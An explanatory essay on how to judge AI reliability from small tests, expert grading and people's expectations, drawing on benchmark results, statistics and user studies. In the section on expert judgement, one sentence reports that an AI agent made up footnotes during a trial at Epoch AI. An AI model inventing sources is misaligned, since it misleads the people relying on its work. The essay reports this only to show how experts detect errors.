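First Proof (2026) ran another round in October. ProofCouncil, now built on newer models, solved nine of the ten problems, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own. Each result was two better than the matching entry in June. But if ProofCouncil's 16 successes across the two rounds had fallen at random among 20 equally hard problems, nine or more would have landed in the October round 29% of the time. Its rise from seven to nine is weak evidence of progress by itself, though other tests of the newer models make progress likely. The problems and the scoring also changed between rounds, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the results into one success rate.

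Small tests are more informative when the difference between systems is large. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the October scores of the other three entries as four, three and zero. The system with zero, Humanize, used a model with downloadable weights. ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems. If the two systems were equally good, each of those nine problems would have been equally likely to favour either one, and the chance of all nine favouring ProofCouncil would be 1 in 512, so ten problems were enough to separate them.

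The entry with three successes, Anthropic's Siege, declined to answer five of the ten problems. The October rules encouraged this by giving wrong answers negative scores. Siege succeeded on 30% of all the problems but on 60% of those it answered, and a mathematician who has to check every proof may care more about the 60%.

### Repeated questions and new questions

First Proof gave each system one attempt at each problem. Trying different problems shows how well a system handles the range of work they come from, while ten attempts at a single problem would show how consistently it handles that problem.

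Whether it is more useful to repeat one task or try many different ones depends on the job. An accountant who wants to automate one monthly report will learn more by running that report many times, preferably with different months' data, while one who wants help with whatever clients send in will learn more by using each trial on a new request.

How much you learn from repeating a task depends on how a system's failures are spread across tasks. System A from the first section always solves the same eight tasks in ten, so repeating a task adds no information. System B has an 80% chance of solving each task, so repeating one is as informative about its average as trying a new one.

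Most systems fall somewhere between the two. Suppose a trial uses m questions with r attempts at each. Let B be the variance of the success rate from one question to another, and let W be the average variance between attempts at the same question. The variance of the overall score is then

B/m + W/(mr)

Extra attempts reduce only the second term. The first falls only when the tester adds questions. Statisticians express the balance between them as a correlation, ρ = B/(B + W), which is 1 for System A and 0 for System B. The trial then carries as much information about the average as this number of independent attempts:

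mr / (1 + (r − 1)ρ)

If a model attempts each of 20 questions five times, the 100 attempts are equivalent to about 33 independent ones when the correlation between attempts at the same question (ρ) is 0.5, and to 20 when ρ is 1. In the second case, 100 attempts with no failures would put the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate at 14%, instead of the 3% that would apply if all the attempts were independent.

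Different questions can also form clusters. A tax adviser might take 30 questions from three client files, ten from each. If one file contains a badly scanned table, the system may get most of that file's questions wrong for the same reason. With a correlation of 0.3 within files, the 30 questions provide about as much information as eight independent ones. Using one question from each of 30 files would avoid the problem, but the test would take longer to prepare.

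### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam*, released on 24 November 2026, combines repeated attempts with small variations of each question. Kelly and colleagues began by collecting popular posts from X and Reddit in which new models had made elementary mistakes. The mistakes involved logic, images, arithmetic and counting, following instructions, and questions with false premises. The researchers added examples from public lists of failures and from elementary exams to make a pilot set of 500 questions, which they sorted into 23 basic skills.

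They then wrote new questions, so that models could not have seen them in training. Each of these "seed" questions had to test a single skill and meet three conditions, which the researchers call virality criteria:

- simplicity, meaning that the task and the mistake are easy to explain;
- relatability, meaning that people can solve it with common sense or by looking, without special knowledge;
- shock value, meaning that a failure looks absurd for a model that can do advanced mathematics.

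The researchers also tried each seed four times on each of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. In all, 321 seeds met the requirements.

The finished benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families, covering 20 of the skills. Each family has a seed question and three variations. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the variations change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. One published question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. More than half of the families include images.

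The main measure, family pass^4, extends pass^k from one question to a family of four. A model passes if it answers all four questions correctly on all four attempts, or 16 correct answers in total. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models without web search or the ability to run code. The top five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five scored 100% on family pass@4, which measures whether a model can succeed within four attempts, so their failures came from inconsistency on tasks they could do. The weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6% on family pass^4.

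GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, with 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% on family pass^4. If each of its answers had the same independent 97.8% chance of being right, it would have completed only 70% of the families (0.978¹⁶) without an error. Its actual score is much higher because its mistakes cluster in a few families, as System A's do. Across all the models, 73% of wrong answers came from misreading images, most often misjudging positions or paths and miscounting objects. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text.

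Clustering also affects how precise these scores are. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the researchers calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole families 10,000 times, because the four questions in each family are so alike. If each family counts as one trial, Astra's 92.4% has a margin of about 4.5 points either way. Counting all 544 questions as separate trials would halve that margin and make the ranking of models with similar scores look more certain than it is.

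A question could be a seed only if at least one of the panel's 20 answers to it was wrong, which limits what the scores mean. If every model on the panel has a 0.1% chance of getting a question wrong, the question has a 2% chance of being eligible. With a 1% error rate the chance is 18%, and with a 20% error rate it is 99%. The filter therefore removes most of the questions that models almost always get right, and these may be the great majority of the easy questions people ask. Astra's error rate on easy questions in general is probably much lower than the 2.2% measured here on single attempts.

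Faisal reports that four human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the leading models' 96% to 98%. At least three of the four had answered every seed in the final set correctly, so the selection favoured people and worked against the models. Comparing the raters' 90.8% with the models' 85.8% on family pass^4 would be unfair, because nobody asked the raters to give 16 correct answers in a row. The benchmark is good evidence that strong models are inconsistent on some simple tasks, especially visual ones, but it isn't evidence that people would do better under the same rule.

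### Deciding when to stop

A tester who can't run hundreds of trials can still decide between two possible levels of reliability and let the results determine when to stop testing. Abraham Wald (1945) developed a method for this in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*.

Suppose an office would use a system that is 99% reliable but not one that is 90% reliable, and will accept a 5% risk of error in either direction. The tester keeps a running ratio of how likely the results so far would be from a 99% system to how likely they would be from a 90% system. The ratio starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, and each failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.10, or 0.1. The tester chooses 99% if the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05, or 19, and chooses 90% if it falls to 1/19.

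With no failures, the ratio after n trials is 1.1ⁿ. It is 17.4 after 30 successes and 19.2 after 31, so 31 successes in a row are enough to accept the system. One failure is never enough to reject it, but raises the number of successes needed to 56. Two failures within the first 19 trials lead to rejection.

A system that succeeds 99% of the time has a 73% chance of passing all of its first 31 trials, compared with 4% for a system that succeeds 90% of the time. A sequential test, whose length depends on the results, takes an average of about 40 trials for the 99% system and 25 for the 90% system. A fixed-length test with the same error limits would need 61.

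A run of 31 successes favours 99% reliability over 90%, but it doesn't prove that the system is 99% reliable. By the formula for a clean run, the failure rate could still be as high as about 9%. A system that is 95% reliable would pass all 31 trials 20% of the time. An office that would regret adopting such a system should test 99% against 95% instead, which takes 72 straight successes with the same error limits.

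The tester has to set the rule before starting and count every trial, rather than blame a first failure on a badly worded prompt and start again. A system that fails 10% of the time has a 35% chance of passing all ten trials, but if the tester allows three separate sets of ten, the chance of passing at least one set is 72%.

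## How experts judge the answers they get

The calculations for short trials assume that the tester recognises every failure, but even a good expert will miss some. A tax lawyer will probably catch a wrong rate in an AI-written memo at once, but may not notice a missing exemption, because nothing on the page looks wrong. An invented court case looks real until somebody checks it, and an accounting mistake can sound plausible to anyone who isn't an accountant.

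Experts can judge an answer more easily when they have something to compare it with. When an AI agent made up footnotes in Anson Ho's trial at Epoch AI, he could check them against the original article, whereas a lawyer who asks for a new memo has no correct version to compare it with.

### What missed errors do to the score

Suppose a system succeeds at a rate r, and the expert notices a share d of its failures. The failures that the expert notices make up d(1 − r) of all the answers, so the success rate appears to be

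1 − d(1 − r)

If the system is right 80% of the time and the expert catches half of its errors, it appears to be right 90% of the time. An office that relies on this figure will get twice as many bad answers as it expects.

The same correction applies when the tester finds no failures. If the tester finds none in twenty answers, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 14%, but only for failures the tester can recognise. If the tester recognises half of all failures, the bound on the true failure rate is 28%.

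Missed errors can also make the less reliable of two systems look better. Suppose System A is right 85% of the time and makes obvious mistakes, of which the expert catches 80%. System B is right 80% of the time, but its mistakes are plausible and the expert catches 40%. To the expert, A appears to be right 88% of the time and B 92%. This could easily happen when a new model replaces one whose typical mistakes the expert has learned to spot.

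Experts sometimes reject correct answers as well. If they reject a share f of them, the apparent success rate becomes r(1 − f) + (1 − d)(1 − r). With r at 80% and d at one half, an f of 12.5% makes the apparent rate 80% again. The expert would then have the right overall figure despite misjudging a fifth of the answers.

A tester can estimate d by asking a second expert to check the same answers independently. Suppose the first expert finds 12 errors and the second finds 10, with 8 in common. The first has caught 8 of the second's 10, which suggests a d of about 80% and a total of about 15 errors. This estimate of d will be too high if both experts tend to miss the same errors, which may well happen with omissions. The tester can also check d by planting a few known errors among the answers.

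### The documents the lawyers never saw

Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, measured how much experts can overlook when an answer is incomplete. They studied STAIRS, an IBM program that searched documents for words the user chose. The database held almost 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, for the defence in a large corporate lawsuit. The two main defence lawyers made 51 requests for information, and two paralegals turned these into searches. The lawyers had said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents. They read the results and asked for more searches until they stated in writing that they were satisfied.

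Blair and Maron measured the results for 40 of the requests and used the other 11 to check their methods. On average, the searches found about 20% of the relevant documents. The best search found 79% and the worst found 3%.

The lawyers had some reason to be satisfied, because 79% of the documents they received were relevant. Anyone can calculate this share, called precision, by reading the results. Recall, the share of all relevant documents that a search finds, also depends on documents the reader hasn't seen.

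To estimate recall, the researchers had to find relevant documents that the searches had missed. For most requests, less than 2% of the database was relevant, so a random sample of manageable size from the whole database would have contained very few relevant documents. Instead, the researchers chose groups of unretrieved documents that seemed likely to include relevant ones and sampled them at random. The lawyers graded the samples without knowing that their searches had missed these documents.

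Suppose a search finds 80 relevant documents. The researchers pick out 2,000 unretrieved documents and draw 200 of them at random, and the lawyer marks 32 of the 200 as relevant. That suggests 320 of the 2,000 are relevant, so recall is 80 out of 400, or 20%. Any relevant documents elsewhere in the database would make recall lower, so Blair and Maron treated their estimates as maximum values.

The searches failed mostly because people had written about the same thing in different words. The lawyers wanted everything about an accident, but some of those involved had called it an "unfortunate situation" or "difficulty". One technical problem appeared under at least five names. The researchers spent a 40-hour week searching from one name to the next and stopped only because they ran out of time.

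The lawyers graded consistently, hardly changing their judgements when the researchers secretly gave them some of the same documents again. The lawyers also ran five of the searches themselves and found 15% of the relevant documents, compared with 11% for the paralegals, a difference that could be due to chance. Their skill in judging documents did not help them estimate how many relevant ones the searches had missed.

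The study covers one lawsuit and two lawyers, and the 75% is the standard the lawyers set in advance, since nobody asked them for an estimate after each search. A modern language model should also handle "unfortunate situation" better than a keyword search did. But a lawyer who asks one for all the relevant documents still sees only what it returns. For omissions like these, d is close to zero unless someone samples the rest of the file. Blair and Maron needed six months, six support staff and almost half a million dollars to do that properly, although an office could learn a good deal from reading 200 of the documents the search left out.

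### Long explanations on unfamiliar subjects

Readers who can't check an answer themselves may rely on how well the system explains it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 301 American adults, most of whom had no expertise in the subjects. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. The researchers chose questions on which the models varied in confidence, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly.

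Participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Across random pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, they rated the correct one higher about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probabilities the models assigned to their answers, which participants could not see, were higher for the correct answer 75% to 78% of the time.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one had 34. The briefest version had about nine words and gave only the answer and the model's confidence level. Longer explanations made participants more confident, but no better at picking out the correct answers. Their success rate was 54% with long explanations and 57% with the briefest version.

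On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answer after seeing the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time, so their changes made the results slightly worse.

Participants were less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure". They distinguished right from wrong answers better when such phrases matched the model's internal probabilities, but they did not answer more questions correctly themselves.

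Current models would get far more of these questions right, so the experiments are a poor guide to how much people overrate AI today. The effect of length comes from how people read and may well persist, though tests of GPT-3.5 can't confirm that. Specialists reading about their own subject can also draw on what they know, but when an answer moves into a neighbouring field, they are in much the same position as the participants.

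### Developers' estimates of their own speed

People can misjudge the effect of AI even on work they know very well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on open-source projects that they had contributed to for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether the programmers could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

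Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had saved them 20%, but tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Experts in economics had predicted a saving of 39%, and experts in machine learning 38%.

The developers also supplied the measured times by reporting how long they had spent on each task. They went wrong in the overall comparison between working with and without AI. A developer who finishes a task with AI never sees how long the task would have taken without AI, and has to imagine the difference.

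The trial measured speed, so it does not show how often the AI's code was correct. It is still relevant to spot-checks because the developers held a mistaken belief about AI even after weeks of using it on familiar work. If experts can be this wrong about something as simple as time, their sense that a session with AI went well is weak evidence that its answers were right.

The size of the slowdown is uncertain, since the confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%. The setting also made it hard for AI to help, because the projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict quality standards, and fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before. The 19% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of AI's effect on programming in 2026.

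METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and a larger group. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the results were unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. In the raw figures (METR, 2026), ten developers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero effect.

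The developers' choices distorted these figures. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. Another did not finish any task where AI was forbidden. METR thinks the true time savings were probably larger than those in the raw results, and adds that a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour may have made developers choosier.

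In the first trial, one participant had already held back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, as he wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*. The slowdown may therefore apply only to the kinds of tasks developers were willing to submit. But whether developers hold a task back depends on how much time they expect AI to save, and the first trial showed that such expectations can be badly wrong.

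In November 2026, METR tried a different design in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours to speed up the same program for training a model, and METR randomly assigned each of them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants couldn't hold back a task, and none had to work without AI. However, this design can't show how either model compares with no AI, and the pilot covered only one task.

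METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower estimates of how much more valuable their work had become, with medians of 1.4 to 2 times depending on the wording of the question. The two estimates can differ because AI can save a lot of time on tasks that were hardly worth doing, such as building an elaborate display for some data. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. The survey didn't measure how long tasks took, so it can't show how accurate the answers were.

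### Harsh ratings for visible errors

Errors that experts do notice can make them rate a system too low. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, asked 33 volunteers to act as safety auditors. They looked at 48 sequences of ten images showing people near railway tracks. A simulated AI had highlighted the people it detected, and the volunteers rated its performance from 0 to 100.

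Sequences without a mistake scored 95 on average. The score fell to 66 if the AI had missed someone who was hard to see, and to 54 if it had missed someone in plain sight. Even when the AI missed people in only two of the ten images, the scores were 73 and 64, respectively.

Once the AI had missed people in more than two images, further misses barely changed the average score, which was about 56 for misses in three images and about 58 for misses in all ten. The volunteers also rated each image separately, and these ratings were higher. When the missed people were in plain sight, the ten image ratings averaged 69, compared with 54 for the whole sequence.

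Danger had the largest effect, although Müller had told the volunteers that the AI could not assess it. The score was 36 when the AI missed a hard-to-see person on the tracks close to the train, and 82 when the missed person was far away and clear of the tracks.

A low score may be reasonable if it reflects how serious a mistake was, since one missed person can mean a death. It becomes misleading when read as a success rate, because the scores hardly changed between three misses and ten. An expert running a spot-check can avoid this confusion by recording whether each answer is correct and, separately, how much harm any error would do. Professional railway auditors might be more careful than volunteers from a university's participant pool.

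### Knowing that the work came from AI

People can rate the same work differently depending on who they are told wrote it. In sixteen online experiments, researchers showed people AI-written poems and stories and told some of them that a person was the author. In one experiment, 1,342 Americans rated poems labelled as ChatGPT's work lower for quality, creativity and enjoyment than the same poems labelled as a poet's. In another, with 2,755 participants, the AI label lowered enjoyment but had no clear effect on ratings of quality or creativity.

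The researchers also asked some readers to judge a text's artistry and others to judge its objective quality and coherence. The AI label lowered ratings in both groups, with no clear difference between them. It still lowered ratings when readers first read an article about AI's impressive abilities.

These were ordinary readers judging fiction and poetry. Readers can reasonably care whether a person wrote a poem, but a tax calculation is right or wrong whoever did it. The label probably matters less when an expert can check an answer against a known result, and more when they are judging style or whether an argument is convincing.

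For professional work, the label might even raise the rating. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, review research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions too readily, including evidence that incorrect AI outputs led radiologists away from diagnoses they would otherwise have got right.

Qi and Wang also built a mathematical model of people working with AI, in which those who overrate the system put too little effort into each project. In a spot-check, less effort would mean catching fewer errors. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time. An expert who catches 80% of its errors sees a success rate of 92%. If growing trust makes the expert check less carefully and catch only 30%, the apparent rate rises to 97%, although the system has not improved.

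### Blind grading and GDPval

In blind grading, graders do not know whether a person or an AI system produced the work. OpenAI used this method for its GDPval benchmark. *Giving your AI a Job Interview*, an article in the newsletter One Useful Thing, describes how the company built the test.

OpenAI asked professionals in fields such as finance, law and retail, with an average of 14 years' experience, to write realistic projects that would each take an expert about four to seven hours. Several AI models then did every project, as did other professionals, whom OpenAI paid by the hour. A third group of experts graded the results without knowing which came from AI, and spent more than an hour on each project.

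One Useful Thing describes results in which the best models beat professionals at software development and personal financial advice, while pharmacists, industrial engineers and estate agents easily beat the best model. A grader who knew whether an answer came from a person or a model might have favoured either side.

Comparing AI answers with human ones also gives experts a realistic standard. An expert who sees only an AI-written memo may judge it against a perfect one, but the office's real alternative is a colleague's memo, which will also have faults. If graders are equally likely to miss errors in both, the comparison still ranks them correctly but understates the gap. For example, if the professionals are right 90% of the time and the AI 80%, and graders catch half of all errors, the scores will be 95% and 90%, a gap of five points instead of ten.

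Blind grading can't correct for errors that are harder to spot in AI work than in human work. If professionals get 10% of answers wrong and an AI gets 20% wrong, but graders catch 80% of the professionals' errors and only 30% of the AI's, the professionals will score 92% and the AI 94%. Giving graders more than an hour for each question helps, as does requiring them to look up citations and check for omissions against a list drawn up in advance.

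An expert can run a small version of this test with one colleague's help. The colleague takes ten past requests that somebody in the office has already answered and gets the AI system to answer them too. The colleague then puts all 20 answers in the same format, removes the names, shuffles them and keeps a list of which is which. The expert grades everything before seeing the list. The expert can also guess the source of each answer, because graders may recognise AI by its style. If the guesses are right much more than half the time, the grading was not really blind.

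## How people predict performance on tasks they have not tried

An accountant who correctly grades an AI system's answer to a tax puzzle still has to guess how the system would do on invoices, forecasts and letters to clients. A similar guess about a new colleague would be fairly safe, because people who can solve tax puzzles can nearly always check an invoice. The guess is riskier with AI because a system can do well on tasks that people find hard and badly on tasks that they find easy.

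Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, describe the limit of AI's abilities as a jagged frontier, because two tasks that look equally hard to a person can lie on opposite sides of it. The length of a task can also matter. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison in which the top AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but half as high when they had 32. Agents have since become much better at long tasks, but the paper also cites a 2026 report in which robots succeeded at only 12% of real household tasks. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a high average is of limited use to people who can't tell where the weak spots are.

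### Which tasks people hand over

A benchmark score is an average over tasks the designers chose. Let p(x) be task x's share of the benchmark, and let t(x, f(x)) be 1 if model f does that task correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The score is then the sum of p(x) t(x, f(x)) over all tasks.

In practice, users decide what to give the model. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, therefore replace p(x) with h(x|f), the share of the work people hand to model f that consists of task x:

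performance in use = Σₓ h(x|f) t(x, f(x))

This is the weighted average from the accountant example in the first section, except that the weights now depend on what people believe about the model. A better model gets more tasks right, which raises t. But it can also change h by making people confident enough to hand over tasks it can't do.

Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. Both get every arithmetic question right, but Model 1 can't do anything else. Model 2 can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. Model 2 is therefore at least as good as Model 1 on every question. The user of Model 1 soon realises that it can only do arithmetic and uses it only for that. The user of Model 2 sees it solve advanced problems, concludes that it can do all mathematics, and gives it every question. With 100 questions of each kind,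 the results are as follows.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions handed over | 100 | 300 |
| Correct answers | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 100 |
| Success rate in use | 100% | 67% |

Model 2 gives the second user 100 more correct answers than Model 1 would have, but also 100 more wrong ones. If a wrong answer does more harm than a correct one does good, the user would have been better off with Model 1, the weaker model.

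Vafa and colleagues also prove that if one model is at least as good as another on every question, and neither is always right or always wrong, there is some way of choosing tasks that gives the weaker model a higher success rate in use. The proof doesn't show that real people choose tasks this way.

### How one answer changes expectations

To find out how people form these beliefs, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements through Prolific, a website where members of the public take part in studies for pay. The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks and ranged from law and business to logic puzzles. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate.

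In a pilot with random pairs of questions, most answers to one question didn't change people's estimates for the other. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs where the answer would change them. By the end, BERT ranked a pair that changed people's estimates above one that didn't 81% of the time, so the revisions followed a pattern. For instance, BERT predicted that a wrong answer in chemistry would affect expectations about a question on metabolism, but that a correct answer about a television sitcom would not affect expectations about arithmetic. It also predicted more revisions after wrong answers than after correct ones.

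Reasonable expectations about how a model will perform on an untried task can still be wrong. People who saw a model answer an economics calculation correctly became more confident that it could do a basic sum. Llama-2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, got the economics calculation right but the sum wrong.

The researchers then compared people's expectations with the actual answers of eight models. If b is a person's estimated probability that an answer will be correct, the expectation earns b points when the model is right and α(1 − b) points when it is wrong, where α is the number of correct answers that one error cancels out. The person should use the model only when its chance of being right is above α/(1 + α), which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99.

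With scores rescaled to a maximum of 1, GPT-4 scored highest at the 50% threshold, at 0.569, while Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored 0.466. At the 99% threshold, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, below Alpaca's 0.392. Vafa and colleagues concluded that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

The evidence for this reversal is thin. The expectations came from using BERT to imitate the survey participants, none of whom had to decide whether to use GPT-4. The comparison used 500 sampled pairs of questions, so a gap of 0.013 may be due to chance. At the 99% threshold, the score is close to the average doubt people had about the questions a model got wrong, so the scores mean that people gave each model a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. Someone who required 99% confidence would not have given the model most of them.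 The survey is better evidence that people generalise from single answers in predictable ways, though it doesn't cover what they conclude after seeing ten answers.

### The model of human projection

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) propose in *Human Learning about AI* that people generalise by "human projection", assuming that what is hard or easy for people is hard or easy for AI.

Their model begins with how people judge one another. Each person has a single level of ability in a field, and the chance of success rises with ability and falls with the difficulty of the task. Suppose a job candidate is either strong or weak, with these chances of success:

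| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Strong candidate | 90% | 60% |
| Weak candidate | 60% | 20% |

A weak candidate is four times as likely as a strong one to fail the easy task (40% against 10%), but only twice as likely to fail the hard one (80% against 40%), so failing the easy task is stronger evidence of weakness. Succeeding at the hard task is stronger evidence of strength, because a strong candidate is three times as likely as a weak one to succeed at it (60% against 20%), but only one and a half times as likely to succeed at the easy one (90% against 60%).

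Human projection carries this reasoning over to AI. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that a person thinks a task has for AI as

λ × (its difficulty for people) + (1 − λ) × (its difficulty for AI)

where λ runs from 0, for no projection, to 1, for full projection. If a system is equally likely to fail on tasks that people find easy and tasks that people find hard, both kinds of failure are equally informative. Someone with a high λ will still treat the easy failure as much worse.

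Dreyfuss and Raux think this can be rational. Most users know little about how an AI system works, so human performance is a natural starting point. Someone who ignored it and learned about each task separately would make fewer false assumptions but would learn more slowly.

### Predicting ChatGPT's mathematics

To test the model, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks on which AI's success was unrelated to how hard people found them. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international mathematics test for schools, and measured how many adults on Prolific got each one wrong. They also gave the problems to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5, which got 82% right and failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty.

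In a separate experiment, 911 people each tried ten of the problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had answered each one correctly. Their average estimate was 80%, which was almost exactly right. But they expected about 90% on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, so they overestimated ChatGPT on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones. Their estimates explained only 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's results. When another 222 people predicted how other humans had done, their estimates explained 39%.

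The researchers also showed participants one of ChatGPT's answers and asked them to revise a prediction about a different, hard problem. The fitted results imply that a success on a hard problem raised expectations by about 13 percentage points more than a success on an easy one, and that a failure on an easy problem lowered them by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. Both effects are consistent with human projection, although the one for failures is fairly small.

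Unlike ChatGPT 3.5, Google's Bard did worse on problems that people found harder. Its score fell by about 3 percentage points for every 10-point rise in the share of people who failed, so human difficulty weakly predicted its performance. GPT-4 made few errors at any difficulty level, so there was much less for people to mispredict. School mathematics would be an even poorer test of how people project human difficulty onto today's models. The experiments also can't establish how well human difficulty predicts those models' failures on professional work.

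### Sixty rounds of delegation

People might stop projecting once they have seen enough results. In August 2024, Dreyfuss and Raux gave participants 60 problems, half easy for people and half hard, and asked them to assign each one to a person or an AI. After each choice, participants learned whether the person or AI they had picked had succeeded. The researchers selected the problems to produce particular success rates.

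| | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 78% | 66% |
| Hard problems | 23% | 66% |

At the end, participants chose whether people or the AI should solve ten more easy problems and ten more hard ones. The best choice was to give the easy ones to people and the hard ones to the AI.

Fifty-nine participants saw an AI called "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and typed out its sample answers on the screen. Another 58 saw the same AI described as a "black box", without any human features. In the Morgan group, 34% of participants gave the AI all the problems, compared with 15% in the black box group. Fewer participants made the best choice with Morgan (55%) than with the black box (73%).

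The model of human projection explains why people would overgeneralize. Someone who sees the AI beat people on hard problems concludes that it has more ability, and so expects it to beat them on easy ones too. With full projection, splitting the work between people and the AI is never a stable choice, even when it is the best one. After 60 rounds, participants who had worked with Morgan still rated it about level with people on the easy problems. They put Morgan at 71% and people at 72%, when the true figures were 66% for Morgan and 78% for people.

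The groups were small, but an earlier sample of 309 people had also shown less over-adoption with the black box. In that sample, however, the black box did not lead more people to the best choice. Many seem to have misjudged which problems people found harder, so the researchers labelled the problems as grade-school or high-school level for the second sample. The black box also lowered people's expectations of the AI before the first round, which could have reduced over-adoption by itself, but adjusting for those expectations left the difference between the groups almost unchanged.

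Over-adoption also did little harm here. Giving the AI all 20 of the final problems would produce 13.2 correct answers on average, compared with 14.4 for the best split between the AI and people, and 10.1 for using only people.

### Strange errors in parenting advice

Dreyfuss and Raux's third test involved Dewey, a public chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey searches a stock of staff-checked answers and shows the one that best matches the user's question. When it fails, it usually shows a good answer to a different question.

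Some of these failures look stranger than others. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where in the car to install it is useless, but a person might have misunderstood the question that way. Advice on the best brand of baby food is just as useless and much odder. For *Human assessment of chatbot misunderstandings* (Raux, 2024), parents rated real answers for usefulness and for how likely a reasonable person would be to make the same mistake. The researchers then picked five pairs of equally useless answers that differed in strangeness. They registered the design in advance, along with the prediction that stranger errors would put more people off.

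The experiment had 905 participants, who were parents, expecting a child or trying to have one. All saw three useful answers followed by two useless ones. For half the participants, the useless answers were more understandable errors, and for the other half they were stranger ones. After the first error, expectations of the chatbot were about 14 percentage points lower in the group that saw strange errors. Participants then chose between a link to the chatbot and a link to parenting articles, and 49% chose the chatbot after understandable errors, compared with 39% after strange ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the group that saw understandable errors used the chatbot (about 15 people), compared with 1.3% of the other group (about 6 people). Because so few people used it, the link choice is the stronger evidence.

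Most of Dewey's answers were useful, so Dreyfuss and Raux think its strange errors put people off a good chatbot. They could not test whether chatbots that make strange errors tend to be worse overall, because their experiment included only one chatbot. If they do, the parents' caution was partly justified. But strange errors are also easier to notice. A parent who asked about car seats will ignore an answer about baby food, while advice that is nearly on topic could mislead them. Strange errors may therefore reduce trust more than errors that are nearly on topic, even though they do less harm.

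### When easy errors did not matter more

A later experiment did not find the same pattern. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions. One, three or five of the ten failed, on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex ones for others.

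Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. For each task, the computer picked a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. This gave people a reason to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

More errors lowered the average bid, from 27 cents after one error to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. People bid 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had expected errors on easy diagrams to lower bids more.

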